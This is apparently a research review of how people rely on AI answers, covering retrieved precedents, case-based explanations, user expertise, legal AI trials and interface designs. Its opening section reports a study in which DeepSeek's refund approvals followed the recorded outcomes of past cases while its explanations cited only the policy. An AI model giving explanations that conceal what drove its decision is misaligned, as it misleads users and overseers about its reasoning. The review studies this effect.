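A model may use the cases in its prompt in ways its explanation doesn't mention. Yao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *How Retrieved Past Cases Influence LLM Approval Decisions*, gave models 65 refund, warranty and insurance requests, each with three past cases nearly identical to it. They then changed either the facts or the recorded outcomes of those cases.

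In one request, an Airbnb guest wanted a refund because the hot water ran out after ten minutes. The policy covered amenities that didn't work but excluded minor inconveniences. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash approved the request in three of six attempts when it was shown no past cases. Yao and colleagues then added three past cases with weaker claims, including one from guests who had left the hot tap running for an hour. The model never approved the new request when the record showed that all three claims had failed, and it approved the request every time when the record showed that they had succeeded.

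In a sampled explanation for one of those approvals, the model wrote that the hot water was an advertised amenity that did not work. The explanation cited the policy, and a reader could not tell from it that the recorded outcomes had reversed the decision.

Across all the requests, changing the three recorded outcomes from denial to approval raised DeepSeek's approval rate by 39 percentage points. A warning that past decisions might be wrong reduced the effect to 22 points. Three other models also followed the recorded outcomes, but Yao and colleagues detected no such tendency in Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6.1 Terra or GPT-6.1 Sol.

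The facts of the cases had the opposite effect. With the outcomes hidden, DeepSeek approved the hot-water request every time it appeared with the weaker claims and never when it appeared with stronger ones, such as a winter stay with no hot water. All six Claude and GPT models showed the same contrast on average. The models may have learned from the strong cases what the new request lacked, or they may have applied a stricter standard after seeing those cases. The experiment can't distinguish these explanations.

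A wrong outcome in the archive can therefore push the model towards a wrong answer and then appear beside that answer as support. When Yao and colleagues reversed every outcome in a searchable case store, DeepSeek's decisions moved 25 points towards the reversed outcomes. A user would see a decision and several precedents that agreed with it, with no sign that they all shared one error. The effect is probably smaller on ordinary requests, since Yao and colleagues chose requests on which DeepSeek's decisions wavered.

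### Similar cases against lists of features

The most detailed evidence on how people use similar cases comes from earlier prediction systems. In *Understanding the Role of Human Intuition on Reliance in Human-AI Decision-Making*, Chen, Liao and colleagues (2023) studied 26 people, most of them experienced with machine learning. Half judged whether someone earned more than $50,000 a year, and the other half guessed someone's profession from an online biography.

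Participants answered 16 questions alone, then answered them again with predictions from a conventional classifier while thinking aloud. The classifier was right on ten of the 16. For half the questions, participants saw how much each feature, such as age or a particular word, had contributed to the prediction. For the other half, they saw the two most similar people in the training data, with the classifier's prediction and the true answer for each.

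| Accuracy | Income | Profession |
|---|---|---|
| Participants alone | 61.1% | 60.0% |
| With predictions and features | 60.6% | 64.4% |
| With predictions and similar cases | 71.1% | 71.2% |

Participants were more accurate with similar cases than alone, and more accurate than the classifier, which was right 62.5% of the time. Copying the similar people's true answers can't explain this, because that would have given the right answer only 63% of the time on income and 60% on profession.

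Chen and colleagues identify three routes by which people's intuition led them to overrule the classifier.

- They had a strong view of the answer. One participant believed that truck drivers who haul private goods earn good money, and ignored a prediction that contradicted this.
- They knew something about the features. One participant noticed that a biography and two similar ones, both of professors, mentioned "sophisticated" art venues, and rightly rejected the prediction "teacher".
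- They saw signs that the classifier was unreliable, especially when it had been wrong about both similar people.

The published counts suggest that the last route accounts for most of the benefit on decisions where the classifier's prediction was wrong. The table covers those decisions.

| Shown with the wrong prediction | Right alone | Right with the AI |
|---|---|---|
| Two similar people, both misjudged by the classifier | 15 of 23 | 20 of 23 |
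| Two similar people, at least one judged correctly | 23 of 55 | 14 of 55 |
| Features | 31 of 78 | 16 of 78 |

Participants improved when the classifier had misjudged both similar people. Otherwise, they did 16 percentage points worse with similar cases than alone, not much better than the 19-point drop with features. The groups were small and the questions differed, so these figures are only suggestive.

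A chatbot that cites past patients normally shows what happened to them but leaves out what it would have predicted for them, which seems to have been the most helpful information. This is consistent with an earlier experiment in which Wang and Yin showed only examples that the model had judged correctly and found no advantage over features.

Calculated from the counts, the share of right answers that participants kept when the classifier was wrong (RSR) was 63% with similar cases and 42% with features. They switched to the classifier's right answers (RAIR) 62% of the time with similar cases and 71% with features. Similar cases may therefore have made people less reliant on the classifier in general, as well as better at spotting its errors. However, both differences have margins of error above 20 points, and *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* found the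 opposite for RAIR.

Participants' preferences poorly predicted what helped them. Eleven preferred features and ten preferred similar cases, but seven of the eleven who preferred features had done better with similar cases. Thinking aloud probably made participants more careful than they would be at work.

### How people rate case-based explanations

Gates, Leake and Wilkerson (2023), in *Cases are King*, tested a display much like the remedy in the mole example. At Indiana University, 89 people who completed the study saw 12 predictions of whether someone leaving a pub was over the legal alcohol limit for driving. Each prediction came with one of four displays:

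- the most similar past drinker
- the same case with a table of similarities and differences
- the same case with a written comparison
- the same case with the most similar drinker who had the opposite result.

Participants rated on five-point scales how informative and convincing the explanation was, and whether they would trust the system's future decisions. Adding the contrary case lowered the ratings, with convincingness and trust each about 0.3 points lower than when participants saw only the most similar case. The other three displays did not differ significantly from one another. Explaining the search through a series of questions also made no detectable difference.

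Gates and colleagues describe the contrary case as detrimental on these measures. But lower trust may have been the better response, because about half of the predictions were wrong and nobody told the participants which ones. The study recorded no decisions, so it can't show whether the contrary case helped people catch errors.

Dodge collects less favourable findings about explanations that cite similar past cases. In experiments by Binns and colleagues, people who compared several kinds of explanation for automated decisions rated case-based ones as less appropriate and the decision process as less fair. Dodge and colleagues found the same with predictions of whether defendants would reoffend. One participant objected that the system had compared a defendant with only 22 identical people, and that little more than half of them had reoffended.

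These results don't contradict the Indiana study, which compared ways of presenting cases but didn't test any other kind of explanation. The topic probably matters too. People may accept that one drinker's blood alcohol is a guide to another's, but resent the idea that a court should judge a defendant by what strangers did.

Dodge also argues that similarity is unreliable when the data leave out something important. An insurer might match two drivers on age and mileage without knowing that one of them drinks. And most models do not decide by finding the nearest cases, so an explanation that implies they do is misleading. This second objection barely applies to the moderation system built by Lu and colleagues, which decides by a vote among its cases, but it applies more to a language model, which may respond to a case in the opposite way from what the reader expects.

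Showing past cases that contradict a prediction usefully warns someone deciding whether to accept it, and hiding those cases would make a doubtful prediction look solid. In 16% of the reoffending predictions, fewer than half of the people with identical features had the predicted outcome, so the explanation undermined the prediction. Dodge counts this as a defect, but this objection is weaker than the previous one.

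The most serious finding, from Van der Waa and colleagues, is that example-based explanations seemed to persuade people to follow advice even when it was wrong, without improving their performance.

### Precedents that people may ignore

*Case Law Grounding* (Chen and Zhang, 2025) tested whether past decisions help people decide new cases without AI advice. The study recruited 35 members of three Reddit communities to judge whether moderators should remove a comment, and 60 other people to rate how toxic posts were. Some participants worked from written rules. Others saw the 15 most similar past cases with their outcomes, marked the relevant precedents, and then made their own decision.

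Chen and Zhang also calculated the decision that followed from the precedents each person had marked. In four of the five groups, these calculated decisions matched the recorded answers 16 to 23 percentage points more often than the decisions of people who worked from rules. In those four groups, participants' own decisions after reading the same precedents were not significantly better than the rule-based decisions. In the fifth group, only the participants' own decisions were better.

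People could often pick out useful precedents and still not follow them. Users may likewise ignore a case shown beside an AI answer. In most groups, the benefit came from a procedure that made the precedents binding.

The measure favours precedents, though, because it counts a decision as accurate if it matches what the community or group had decided. Following that group's past decisions is therefore a good way to score well, even if those decisions were unwise. Accuracy also depended on the number of cases. It was unpredictable with only one or three, and for one community it was still improving at ten.

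A separate test used language models in place of people, so its results are evidence about automated decisions rather than users. Binding precedents raised accuracy by 21 to 33 points over rules in four of the five groups.

### What carries over to language models

User studies of case-based explanations have long been scarce. Keane and Kenny, whom Dodge quotes, surveyed 1,102 papers on explanation by example and found fewer than five with adequate user testing. Few studies from 2025 and 2026 seem to provide such testing for language models.

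| Source | Who or what decided | What the researchers measured |
|---|---|---|
| Chen and colleagues | People with a classifier's advice | Accuracy and reliance |
| Gates and colleagues | Nobody (people rated predictions) | Quality, convincingness and trust |
| Chen and Zhang | People and, separately, language models | Agreement with recorded answers |
| Wiratunga and colleagues | A language model | Similarity to reference answers |
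| Lu and colleagues | Votes by past cases | Classification accuracy |
| Yao and colleagues | Language models | Changes in approval rates |

Two recent studies use past cases, but their results don't show what a doctor or moderator would do with them. *Composed Vision-Language Retrieval for Skin Cancer Case Search* (2026) evaluates how well a system finds the five past lesions most similar to a patient's. *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?* (2026) gave three models past moderation decisions from the social network Bluesky. Compared with written policy alone, these examples helped two of the models find more violations, but a larger share of what each model flagged was acceptable.

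Other studies involve professionals or students but do not test explanations that cite similar past cases. *AI Assistance for Court Review of Default Judgments* (2026) reports a controlled study in which 66 law students used an assistant that quotes the filings in the case under review, not precedents. *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* (2026) compares three kinds of model output in a study of 101 radiologists, but none of the outputs included retrieved patient cases.

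In *Multi-step retrieval and reasoning improves radiology question answering with large language models* (2025), one radiologist answered the same 104 questions twice. Accuracy rose from 51% to 68% the second time, when the radiologist had material retrieved from the reference site Radiopaedia but no AI answer to accept or reject.

Some earlier findings probably also apply to retrieved cases. In the experiment by Chanda and colleagues, passages that looked supportive seem to have led physicians to give up right answers. A past patient who resembles the current one could easily have the same effect, particularly if the resemblance is visible at a glance. The two-sided arguments tested by Si and colleagues exposed more mistakes but also lost some right answers, and showing the nearest contrary case might involve the same trade-off.

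Retrieved passages have an advantage over model-written explanations because they can expose an error by contradicting the answer. Past cases expose errors less directly, because a past case with a different outcome may differ from the current one in a way that justifies the different outcome. The reader has to judge whether it does, and may not know enough to tell.

The gains that Chen and colleagues found may not occur when a system shows earlier cases without showing how it judged them. A direct test would give people the same right and wrong answers from a language model with no cases, with three agreeing cases, or with the full count of similar cases and the nearest contrary one. Recording each person's answer before and after they see the model's would show whether the fuller display prevents mistakes or only makes people less willing to accept the system's advice.

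## How results vary with the question and the user's expertise

A user can follow a link to check what time a museum closes, but not to settle whether the museum is worth visiting. How useful the link is also depends on the user's expertise. A historian might spot a wrong date without opening the source, while a tourist could miss it even after reading the whole thing. Most experiments so far have given factual questions to lay people, so their results may not hold for other kinds of questions or for experts.

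### Factual and subjective questions

Łajewska and Balog (2026), in *Trust Me on This*, used 30 questions, which ranged from how other frauds compare with Ponzi schemes to which Marvel film is best. For each question, crowd workers saw a better and a worse response and chose the one they trusted more. They then saw the same pair with explanations and chose again. Twenty-one people made 300 comparisons, 100 for each kind of explanation:

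- Source attribution listed the passages behind the better response and labelled the worse one as having no traceable origin.
- Factual grounding linked each statement in the better response to a passage and warned that readers could not check the claims in the worse one.
- Information coverage described the better response as broad and named topics that the worse one had left out.

All the explanations were accurate. Participants favoured the better response in 84 comparisons before they saw the explanations and 165 afterwards. In 69 comparisons they switched from the worse response to the better one. Grounding accounted for 27 of these switches, source attribution for 23 and coverage for 19.

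Differences this small could easily be chance. They also can't be separated from the effect of question type, because Łajewska and Balog mostly used factual questions for attribution and grounding, and complex or controversial ones for coverage. Participants' comments are more informative. On factual questions, some wrote that they couldn't verify a response's numbers without citations. On subjective questions, several dismissed the citations, and one wrote that "sources are not needed".

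The rise from 84 to 165 probably overstates the effect sources would have on their own. The worse response carried an explicit warning, and no control group judged the pairs twice without explanations. Six of the 21 people made 60% of the comparisons. "Better" also meant better sourced or broader, not more accurate. For attribution and grounding, the worse response came from the model's memory, which is often right, so people who rejected it didn't necessarily catch an error.

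### What a source can settle

A single fact is the easiest to check, since one sentence in the source may confirm or refute it. But that sentence has to match every condition in the question. Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne (2026), in *The Decision to Verify*, asked people which global investment firm had recently committed $5 billion to a fund focused on India in 2025. No firm had, but chatbots often named one because they found articles about investments that met only some of the conditions. A reader who opened one of those articles might well mistake it for confirmation.

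An answer that synthesizes many passages takes far more work to check. If it combines ten claims, each with an independent 5% chance of being wrong, the chance that at least one is wrong is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%. *How Much Do Legal RAG Systems Still Hallucinate?* (2026) tested eight legal RAG systems and found that most hallucinations were isolated unsupported claims rather than errors that ran through the whole answer. If one of the ten claims is unsupported, a reader who checks two at random has only a 20% chance of finding it.

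Readers of a synthesis must also notice what it omits. Williams (2026), in *From Process to Evidence*, points out that a lawyer can check a misquoted case against the record, but that an answer gives no sign of a binding precedent it leaves out. Finding that precedent means redoing the research. This may help explain why, in the experiment by Irons and colleagues, synthesized answers were the only ones on which people with model-written explanations did significantly worse than people with the full article.

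An answer to a contested policy question can be one-sided even if every citation is sound. Suppose a chatbot says that rent control reduces the housing supply and cites three studies that found this. A user who opens them can confirm the findings but can't tell whether other studies disagree, so a note about what the answer leaves out would help more than a fourth link. No source can settle how to weigh lower rents for current tenants against fewer homes for newcomers. References may also do little to change firm views, which could explain why their effects were uneven in Li and Aral's experiment.

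Answers about taste usually contain some facts. A source can show whether a recommended Marvel film is suitable for a six-year-old, even though it can't establish which one is best. Users who ignore sources because a question is subjective may fail to check those facts.

### One assistant, several kinds of question

Results can differ between questions even when the users and the system stay the same. The clearest example is the trial with 66 law students from the previous section. Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues (2026), in *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments*, built an assistant with judges and staff at a Los Angeles court. A default judgment is typically a ruling against someone who never responded to a lawsuit. In these cases, companies that buy unpaid debts had filed the lawsuits, and the court had to check that each company's paperwork met a list of legal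 requirements.

For each requirement, the assistant searches the case file, extracts quotations and tables, and confirms that they appear in the original documents. It then recommends "satisfied" or "not satisfied" with a short cited explanation. After 80 minutes of training, each student reviewed 12 cases. One randomly chosen group used the assistant, and the other worked from the files alone.

On average, students with the assistant were 5.3 percentage points more accurate on each requirement and 25.9% faster. The table shows their errors on the five requirements that some filings failed. The counts were calculated from the published rates. Each group made 204 case reviews.

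| Requirement | Defects | Defects missed, alone | Defects missed, with assistant | False alarms, alone | False alarms, with assistant |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Date of last payment | 32 | 3 | 1 | 42 | 23 |
| Debtor's address | 19 | 6 | 7 | 25 | 9 |
| Request matches the complaint | 18 | 7 | 1 | 13 | 18 |
| Balance when the lender wrote off the debt | 14 | 3 | 2 | 26 | 9 |
| Chain of ownership of the debt | 6 | 3 | 3 | 22 | 11 |

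Most of the benefit came from a drop in total false alarms from 128 to 70. Missed defects fell from 22 to 14. The exception was the requirement that the company's request match its original complaint. There, students with the assistant caught six more mismatches but raised five more false alarms, so their accuracy barely changed.

Students saved the most time on requirements that made them search many pages for a specific fact. Worledge and colleagues suggest that assistants may help most when people can check an answer faster than they could find it themselves. That advantage probably shrinks when the assistant reports that something is missing, because no quotation can prove that a payment date, for example, is absent from the file.

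The assistant's accuracy implies about 104 wrong recommendations out of 1,428. Students using the assistant caught most of these errors, but tended to do slightly worse on those items than students without it. On six of the seven requirements tested, students with the assistant were more accurate than unaided students or the assistant alone. This meets Schemmer and colleagues' standard for appropriate reliance, but the margin over the assistant was only one to three points. No group saw the recommendations without the quotations, so the trial can't show how much the quotations contributed.

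### Three kinds of expertise

Expertise can mean knowing the subject, knowing how to judge a source, or knowing how AI systems fail. A knee surgeon, for example, may know nothing about how a chatbot selects its citations.

#### Knowledge of the subject

People who know a subject can reject some errors without opening a source. One wrong answer in Yazan and colleagues' study named French Guiana as the country with the most forest per person. Anyone who knows that French Guiana is part of France could dismiss that answer.

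But the same knowledge can make checking a source seem unnecessary. A business journalist who remembered Alex Chriss as the head of PayPal would have found GPT-5.6 Luna's outdated answer familiar and had little reason to check it. The journalist might also have rejected a correct answer that named Chriss's successor.

In *An Expert Schema for Evaluating Large Language Model Errors*, Martin-Boyle, Humphreys and colleagues (2026) studied how scientists evaluated answers about their own papers. The ten scientists, recruited through NASA's Langley Research Center, had 10 to 45 years of research experience. Each wrote 12 questions about three of their papers, and a RAG system built on Mixtral, an older open model, answered them. The scientists thought aloud as they read the answers and noted any faults, then went through the answers again with a checklist.

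Without the checklist, all ten participants noticed that the system had misinterpreted their papers. One had asked what a diffractive optic is, and the system's answer listed reflection, refraction and absorption as well as diffraction. The device works by diffraction, but the answer would sound convincing to most readers.

Only one of the ten scientists noticed invented citation details without prompting, after spotting a mistake in their own name. With the checklist, eight did according to a summary table, although the text identifies only five. Some of the gain could come from taking a second look, since the checklist always came last. The counts are of scientists rather than errors, so they don't show what share of the invented citations each scientist missed.

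The scientists apparently compared the answers with what they remembered and paid little attention to the references. That is a sensible way to judge an answer about one's own paper, but it would be a bad way to judge one in a neighbouring field, where the same scientist might have to depend on the references.

Experts who read the source can still misjudge it. The physicians who used CORA often gave up a correct answer once a passage seemed to support a wrong one.

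Few studies compare experts and lay people directly. In *Faithful or Just Plausible?* (2026), five physicians and ten lay people rated chatbots' answers to questions of the kind patients ask. The lay people rated every model favourably, with little difference between models. They tended to find ChatGPT's answers harder to understand when physicians rated them as more accurate and complete. They also tended to trust Gemini's answers more when physicians rated them as more accurate. These correlations are weak evidence because there were so few raters, and they concern the answers, not any sources behind them.

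#### Skill in judging sources

Someone who knows little medicine may still know to ask how old a guideline is, which patients it covers and whether a study could establish a cause. This ability to evaluate sources should make people more likely to accept well-sourced answers and reject poorly sourced ones. It could also mislead them if they judge by reputation, since a respected guideline may not apply to the patient in question.

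People who look at more sources do not necessarily judge them well. In the experiment by Yazan and colleagues, 199 people answered six multiple-choice questions with a chatbot that was wrong half the time, and a browser extension recorded the pages they visited. Accuracy was higher among people who consulted other AI tools, but not among those who visited more ordinary web pages.

The choice of errors probably explains part of this result. Yazan and colleagues used the most common misleading answer in the search results as the chatbot's wrong answer, so a web search was likely to find pages that seemed to support it. Web searches might work better against errors the model invented. People also chose their own tools, so those who consulted a second chatbot may have differed in other ways.

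Yazan and colleagues also cite five experiments by Aslett and colleagues, in which searching online about false news articles made people more likely to rate them as true. People with weaker digital skills were especially likely to come across unreliable pages.

#### Experience with AI

Experience can teach people that chatbots invent things, but it also exposes them to many correct answers. Yazan and colleagues found signs of both. People who used chatbots more often trusted them more (a correlation of 0.33) and rated themselves as more familiar with AI (0.41). People who were more familiar with AI tended to be more accurate when the chatbot was wrong.

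Some participants checked every answer because they wrongly assumed that the questions were too hard for the chatbot. Others never saw a need to check. Yazan and colleagues conclude that whether people check depends mainly on their existing attitudes, such as prior trust, rather than on the answer.

However, they measured trust and familiarity after the six questions, so they weren't strictly measuring prior trust. Someone who had just caught the chatbot in three mistakes may have reported less trust because of it. They also excluded anyone who agreed with every answer and finished in under five minutes. This is a reasonable way to remove careless participants, but it may also have removed some of the people who relied on the chatbot most.

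Technical knowledge of AI doesn't replace knowledge of the subject. While developing their checklist, Martin-Boyle and colleagues had a language-model specialist and two scientists label faults in 68 answers. Of the 49 kinds of fault, the specialist and the scientists both identified 20, the scientists alone identified 15, and the specialist alone identified 14. One answer described how a microphone array was tested but omitted the main test. The specialist noted missing detail, whereas a scientist knew which test was missing and that it had provided most of the lessons for improving the array.

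### Law students and lawyers

Lawyers should be good at catching unsupported claims, since they learn to check citations as students and risk sanctions for filing false ones. But studies of legal work mostly measure its quality, so they provide little evidence about how many of an assistant's errors people accept.

*AI-Powered Lawyering* (Schwarcz, Manning and colleagues, 2026) reports the first randomised trial of a retrieval-based legal assistant. According to Law Quadrangle (2025), the University of Michigan law school's magazine, 127 law students each completed six tasks, such as writing to a client or analysing a complaint. They did two without AI, two with OpenAI's reasoning model o1-preview, and two with Vincent AI, which retrieves legal sources.

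LawNext's *Another New Study of Legal AI* (2025) reports that Vincent AI raised the quality of work by 8% to 15% and o1-preview by 10% to 28%, each on four of the six tasks. The gains were mainly in clarity, organisation and professionalism, and the evidence on accuracy was mixed. Work done with Vincent AI contained three hallucinations, compared with 11 for o1-preview. The 2025 abstract of *AI-Powered Lawyering* reports that students using Vincent AI produced roughly as many hallucinations as students who had no AI.

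These totals describe the finished work, so they can't show how well students caught errors. Vincent AI might have produced three hallucinations and the students caught none, or it might have produced 30 and they caught 27. Three would remain either way, but the work's accuracy would be due to the tool in the first case and the students in the second.

A later trial at the University of Minnesota suggests that AI may help weaker work more than stronger work. TaxProf Blog identifies the paper as *Artificial Intelligence and Human Legal Reasoning* (2026), by Bednar, Cleveland, Erbsen and Schwarcz. Students who used AI to synthesise legal materials produced work that was 50% to 70% better, according to University of Minnesota Law School's *Research Insights*, and also did better on a later task without AI. All participants then used AI to revise a memo. According to the abstract, reposted by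 the blog Centennial Man (2026), weaker memos improved and stronger ones got worse.

Perhaps the stronger students accepted changes they should have rejected. But grades are partly luck, so even without AI, memos that scored unusually high the first time would tend to score lower the second time, and unusually low-scoring ones higher. A group that revised without AI would have shown how much of the change was luck.

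There is even less research on practising lawyers. In *Legal Retrieval for Public Defenders* (2026), experienced defenders put 100 queries to Google's NotebookLM, which answers from documents the user supplies, and reported problems with 66% of the answers. These problems included wordiness and incompleteness as well as invented citations. The figure doesn't account for any problems the defenders missed.

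Schwarcz, Das and colleagues (2026) argue in *Thinking Like a Lawyer in the Age of Generative AI* that lawyers, especially junior ones, often struggle to understand AI answers on complex or unfamiliar issues well enough to evaluate them. This is plausible and fits the idea that subject knowledge matters more than general training, but the essay offers it as an explanation for slow adoption, not as a measured error rate.

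Judges in New York may adopt a rule that requires anyone who files an AI-assisted document to review it carefully and make sure it contains no fictitious cases. To know whether such reviews work, courts would need to know how often lawyers accept correct output and catch incorrect output. Williams, who works at a New York appellate court, finds no body of evidence on either rate for generative AI in legal work. Existing studies mostly count how often particular tools fail, without measuring whether a lawyer would notice.

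The court trial by Worledge and colleagues is a partial exception, since it examined how students handled the assistant's mistakes, but it covered only seven narrow requirements. The students also differed from court staff. Unaided, they rejected too many valid items, so the assistant mostly helped by reducing false alarms. The court, by contrast, granted all 92 requests in a sample, including six with defects that should have blocked the judgment. Staff also spend about four minutes on a case, while the students had up to ten. An assistant would have to help staff mainly by exposing defects, and the trial provides less evidence on that.

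### What people say about checking and what they do

Most people say they check at least some of what a chatbot tells them. Ryser, Allwein and Schlippe (2025), in *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations*, surveyed 192 people, mostly in Germany and Switzerland. Of the 187 who used language models, 38% said they always verify the output, 51% selectively and 11% never.

A quarter said they checked answers more when a mistake would have worse consequences. One participant wrote, "If it's ok to be wrong, then I trust the information 100%", but reported only 70% to 80% trust when the answer had to be correct. Another was more likely to check when an error would do more harm, when they knew too little to judge the answer, and when the answer seemed illogical. This resembles the cost-benefit calculation described earlier.

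Some participants checked only answers that looked strange. Ryser and colleagues recommend using this kind of intuition, especially when checking isn't feasible, but warn that it can mislead. Relying on intuition saves time and catches absurd mistakes, but it misses wrong answers that look right, which language models are good at producing.

About half of the participants (49%) said their experience of hallucinations had not changed their trust, while 20% reported a minor decrease and 31% a significant one. Some of the last group lost trust during the survey, when they saw an example of a hallucination, so the figures partly reflect the effect of taking part.

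Self-reports like these should be read with caution. Some participants who said they always verified the output also admitted relying uncritically on the model's summaries. Ryser and colleagues count checking against one's own knowledge as verification, so a person could "always verify" without ever opening a source. They recruited participants through a university, LinkedIn and email, and these people may be more careful than most. They cite a global study by KPMG and the University of Melbourne in which 66% of employees said they relied on AI output without checking its accuracy.

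*When Should I Trust This?* (2026) found that people rated how often they double-checked answers at 3.41 on average, not far above the neutral score of about 3. They neither agreed nor disagreed that they assume answers are accurate until proven otherwise. Their most common ways of checking included searching online for more information and looking at the chatbot's sources.

*Can Legal AI Know When It Is Wrong?* (2026) surveyed 380 Indian law students and found that those who had come across fabricated citations reported checking more often. The researchers think the experience led students to check more. The causation could also run the other way, because students who check more citations will find more fabricated ones.

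Recorded behaviour looks less careful than what people report. The students whom Ouyang and Narechania observed hovered over or clicked on references less than a quarter of the time. Yazan and colleagues' chatbot always linked to its sources, but those links accounted for only 1% of the ordinary web pages that participants visited. Participants may still have checked the answers, because a search button on every page made it easy to look elsewhere. But the low figure suggests that when people say they check an answer, they often don't mean that they open its citations.

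Lawyers' intentions may also be a poor guide to whether they verify AI output. One public defender interviewed for *How Can AI Augment Access to Justice?* (2025) said they would always check the citations. In *Withers v. City of Aberdeen*, a 2026 case that Williams describes, a lawyer filed documents containing hallucinations despite their firm's written policy requiring independent verification.

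People may still be right when they say they check more when the stakes are higher. The surveys and the recordings cover different people, and the recordings come from tasks in which little depended on the answer. Yazan and colleagues found that some people always checked and others never did, but each question was worth the same ten pence. To test the claim, researchers would have to vary the consequences of a mistake and record what the same people do each time.

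## Interface changes meant to improve reliance

Most people don't open sources unprompted, so designers have tried changing what appears with the answer. Some changes only add a warning. Others prompt users to judge a specific claim, weigh conflicting evidence, or decide for themselves before they see the system's answer. Several of these changes make people accept fewer wrong answers, but often fewer right ones too.

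### Noticing a warning

Bo, Wan and Anderson (2025), in *To Rely or Not to Rely?*, gave 400 people advice from GPT-4o, which is now an old model. Participants answered two logic questions from the US law school admission test and estimated how many chickpeas or jellybeans were in two jars. They answered alone, saw the advice, and answered again. One group saw plain advice, and each of the other three saw one change to it:

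- A disclaimer reminded people to verify the information.
- Red and pink highlighting marked the words the model had been least certain about.
- An implicit answer gave the reasoning without the conclusion, which people had to work out.

The table shows how often people followed advice that differed from their first answer. For the jars, any move towards the advice counts as following it, and advice counts as right if it would have improved the estimate.

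| | Logic, right advice | Logic, wrong advice | Jars, right advice | Jars, wrong advice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain advice | 66% | 56% | 91% | 85% |
| Disclaimer | 71% | 44% | 91% | 78% |
| Highlighting | 52% | 38% | 93% | 77% |
| Implicit answer | 58% | 37% | 67% | 57% |

The implicit answer, which hides the conclusion, shows the trade-off most clearly. In the jar task, people followed wrong advice 28 percentage points less often and right advice 24 points less often, and both differences were significant. Given 100 pieces of advice, half of them right, people would follow 14 fewer wrong pieces and 12 fewer right ones. If 80 were right, they would follow about 6 fewer wrong pieces and 19 fewer right ones, so hiding the conclusion would be worthwhile only if following wrong advice did more than three times as much harm as ignoring right advice. People also took much longer when the conclusion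 was hidden.

The disclaimer added little time, and on the logic questions it seemed to make participants follow right advice more often and wrong advice less often. Bo and colleagues conclude that it improved appropriate reliance there, but the evidence is weak. The 5-point rise for right advice was not significant, and the 12-point fall for wrong advice was borderline. The conclusion rests on the ratio between the two rates (p = 0.04), one of 36 comparisons with plain advice. The ratio is also a poor measure, because someone who followed 2% of right advice and 1% of wrong advice would score better than any group in the experiment while ignoring almost all the advice. None of the three interface changes significantly affected final accuracy on either task.

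The disclaimer told people to verify the advice, but the researchers had asked them not to consult outside material, so it could only prompt them to think again. A disclaimer might work better beside a source that people can open. It might also stop working once people have seen it many times, which Bo and colleagues consider likely.

Red highlighting is a poor guide to whether a claim is true. It marked words that the model had given a probability below about 37%, but a model may be unsure of a word because several words would do equally well, as with "big" and "large". On the logic questions, people who saw highlighting gained more confidence after wrong decisions about the advice than after right ones. They also rated the advice as less accurate and less helpful than people who saw it without highlighting. Li and Aral similarly found that uncertainty highlighting lowered average trust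 in AI search.

#### Labels for the whole answer

*When Should I Trust This?* reports the largest test of confidence labels. In it, 5,151 US adults each rated one chatbot answer about a house plant, a physics problem or a blood pressure drug. Some answers were wrong, including one that recommended starting the drug at 500 mg twice a day instead of 100 mg. The researchers assigned "high confidence" and "low confidence" labels regardless of whether the answer was right.

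On a five-point scale, people rated answers labelled "high" as more accurate than answers labelled "low" (3.77 against 3.62). They also rated right answers as more accurate than wrong ones (3.77 against 3.62). The label's effect did not differ significantly between right and wrong answers, so a wrong answer labelled "high" would look about as accurate as a right answer labelled "low".

One version replaced the label with wording about sources. The cautious wording for the house plant was that few sources gave the same instructions, and for the drug, that the sources disagreed. People told right answers from wrong ones about as well with these messages as with plain labels, but they rated this version highest for giving them enough information to judge the answer. Nobody had to act on an answer, and everyone had to look at it for at least 30 seconds, so the experiment can't show whether labels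 change decisions or save time.

Labels may also discourage checking. In interviews for the same study, some people took a confidence score to mean the chance that the answer was right, and others the share of the answer that came from the source. One thought high confidence meant the system had already verified the answer, and said, "So I wouldn't need to do that".

### Judging specific claims

When a warning covers a whole answer, the reader still has to find the mistake. *PaperTrail* (Martin-Boyle, Leckey and colleagues, 2026) introduces a chat tool that is meant to narrow the search by comparing each claim in an answer with the research papers behind it.

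1. Before anyone asks a question, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro goes through each paper and lists its claims one by one. The system attaches sentences from the paper that closely resemble each claim, as evidence.
2. After the chatbot answers a question, Gemini splits the answer into claims and evidence in the same way.
3. The system picks out the paper claims most relevant to the question, and Gemini pairs them with answer claims that mean the same thing. The system then scores how similar the answer's evidence is to the papers' evidence, and flags it as possibly unsupported if the score is below 0.55.

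One of the papers in the study proposes a Mars settlement of 36 people in two villages. If an answer mentions the 36 people but not the two villages, a teal card should show the first claim as included and a red card should show the second as omitted. A bar shows the share of relevant claims the answer covers.

A red card doesn't necessarily mean the answer is faulty, since any short answer leaves things out. A flag may also appear because the system failed to select the right evidence. Martin-Boyle and colleagues tested the first step, extracting claims, on two existing datasets, where it recovered 62% and 88% of the reference claims. Those tests don't measure how often the matches and flags are right.

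#### The comparison with ordinary citations

Twenty-six researchers at NASA each edited two drafts of about 300 words written by Gemini. One draft compared four papers on Mars exploration, and the other defended one of the papers against likely criticism. Participants could ask the chatbot about the papers as they worked. They used PaperTrail for one draft and ordinary citations for the other. With ordinary citations, clicking on a sentence in the chatbot's reply showed the original source text. The suggested time was 20 minutes per draft.

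The study measured reliance by how much of the draft survived:

reliance = 1 − (words inserted, deleted or replaced ÷ length of the longer version)

The calculation ignores very common words such as "the". Someone who replaces 25 of the 100 remaining words has a reliance of 0.75.

| | Ordinary citations | PaperTrail |
|---|---|---|
| Trust in the model (1–7) | 4.22 | 3.68 |
| Reliance (0–1) | 0.73 | 0.75 |
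| Confidence in the edits and final text (1–7) | 4.27 | 4.05 |
| Workload | 4.10 | 4.12 |
| Usability | 5.05 | 4.48 |

Trust and usability were significantly lower with PaperTrail. The other differences could easily be due to chance. The study didn't establish how accurate the chatbot's replies were, so it's unclear whether the drop in trust was an improvement. The cluttered screen may also have made people trust the model less.

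#### Why lower trust didn't lead to more editing

Martin-Boyle and colleagues mainly blame time pressure and mental effort. Over half of the participants mentioned a lack of time, and one wrote that it made them depend on the AI more. New questions took about 90 seconds to answer. But the suggested time was the same for both interfaces, and participants reported almost exactly the same workload. Time pressure might still have limited everyone's editing and hidden any difference between the interfaces, although some participants clearly found time to edit, since the average draft changed by about a quarter.

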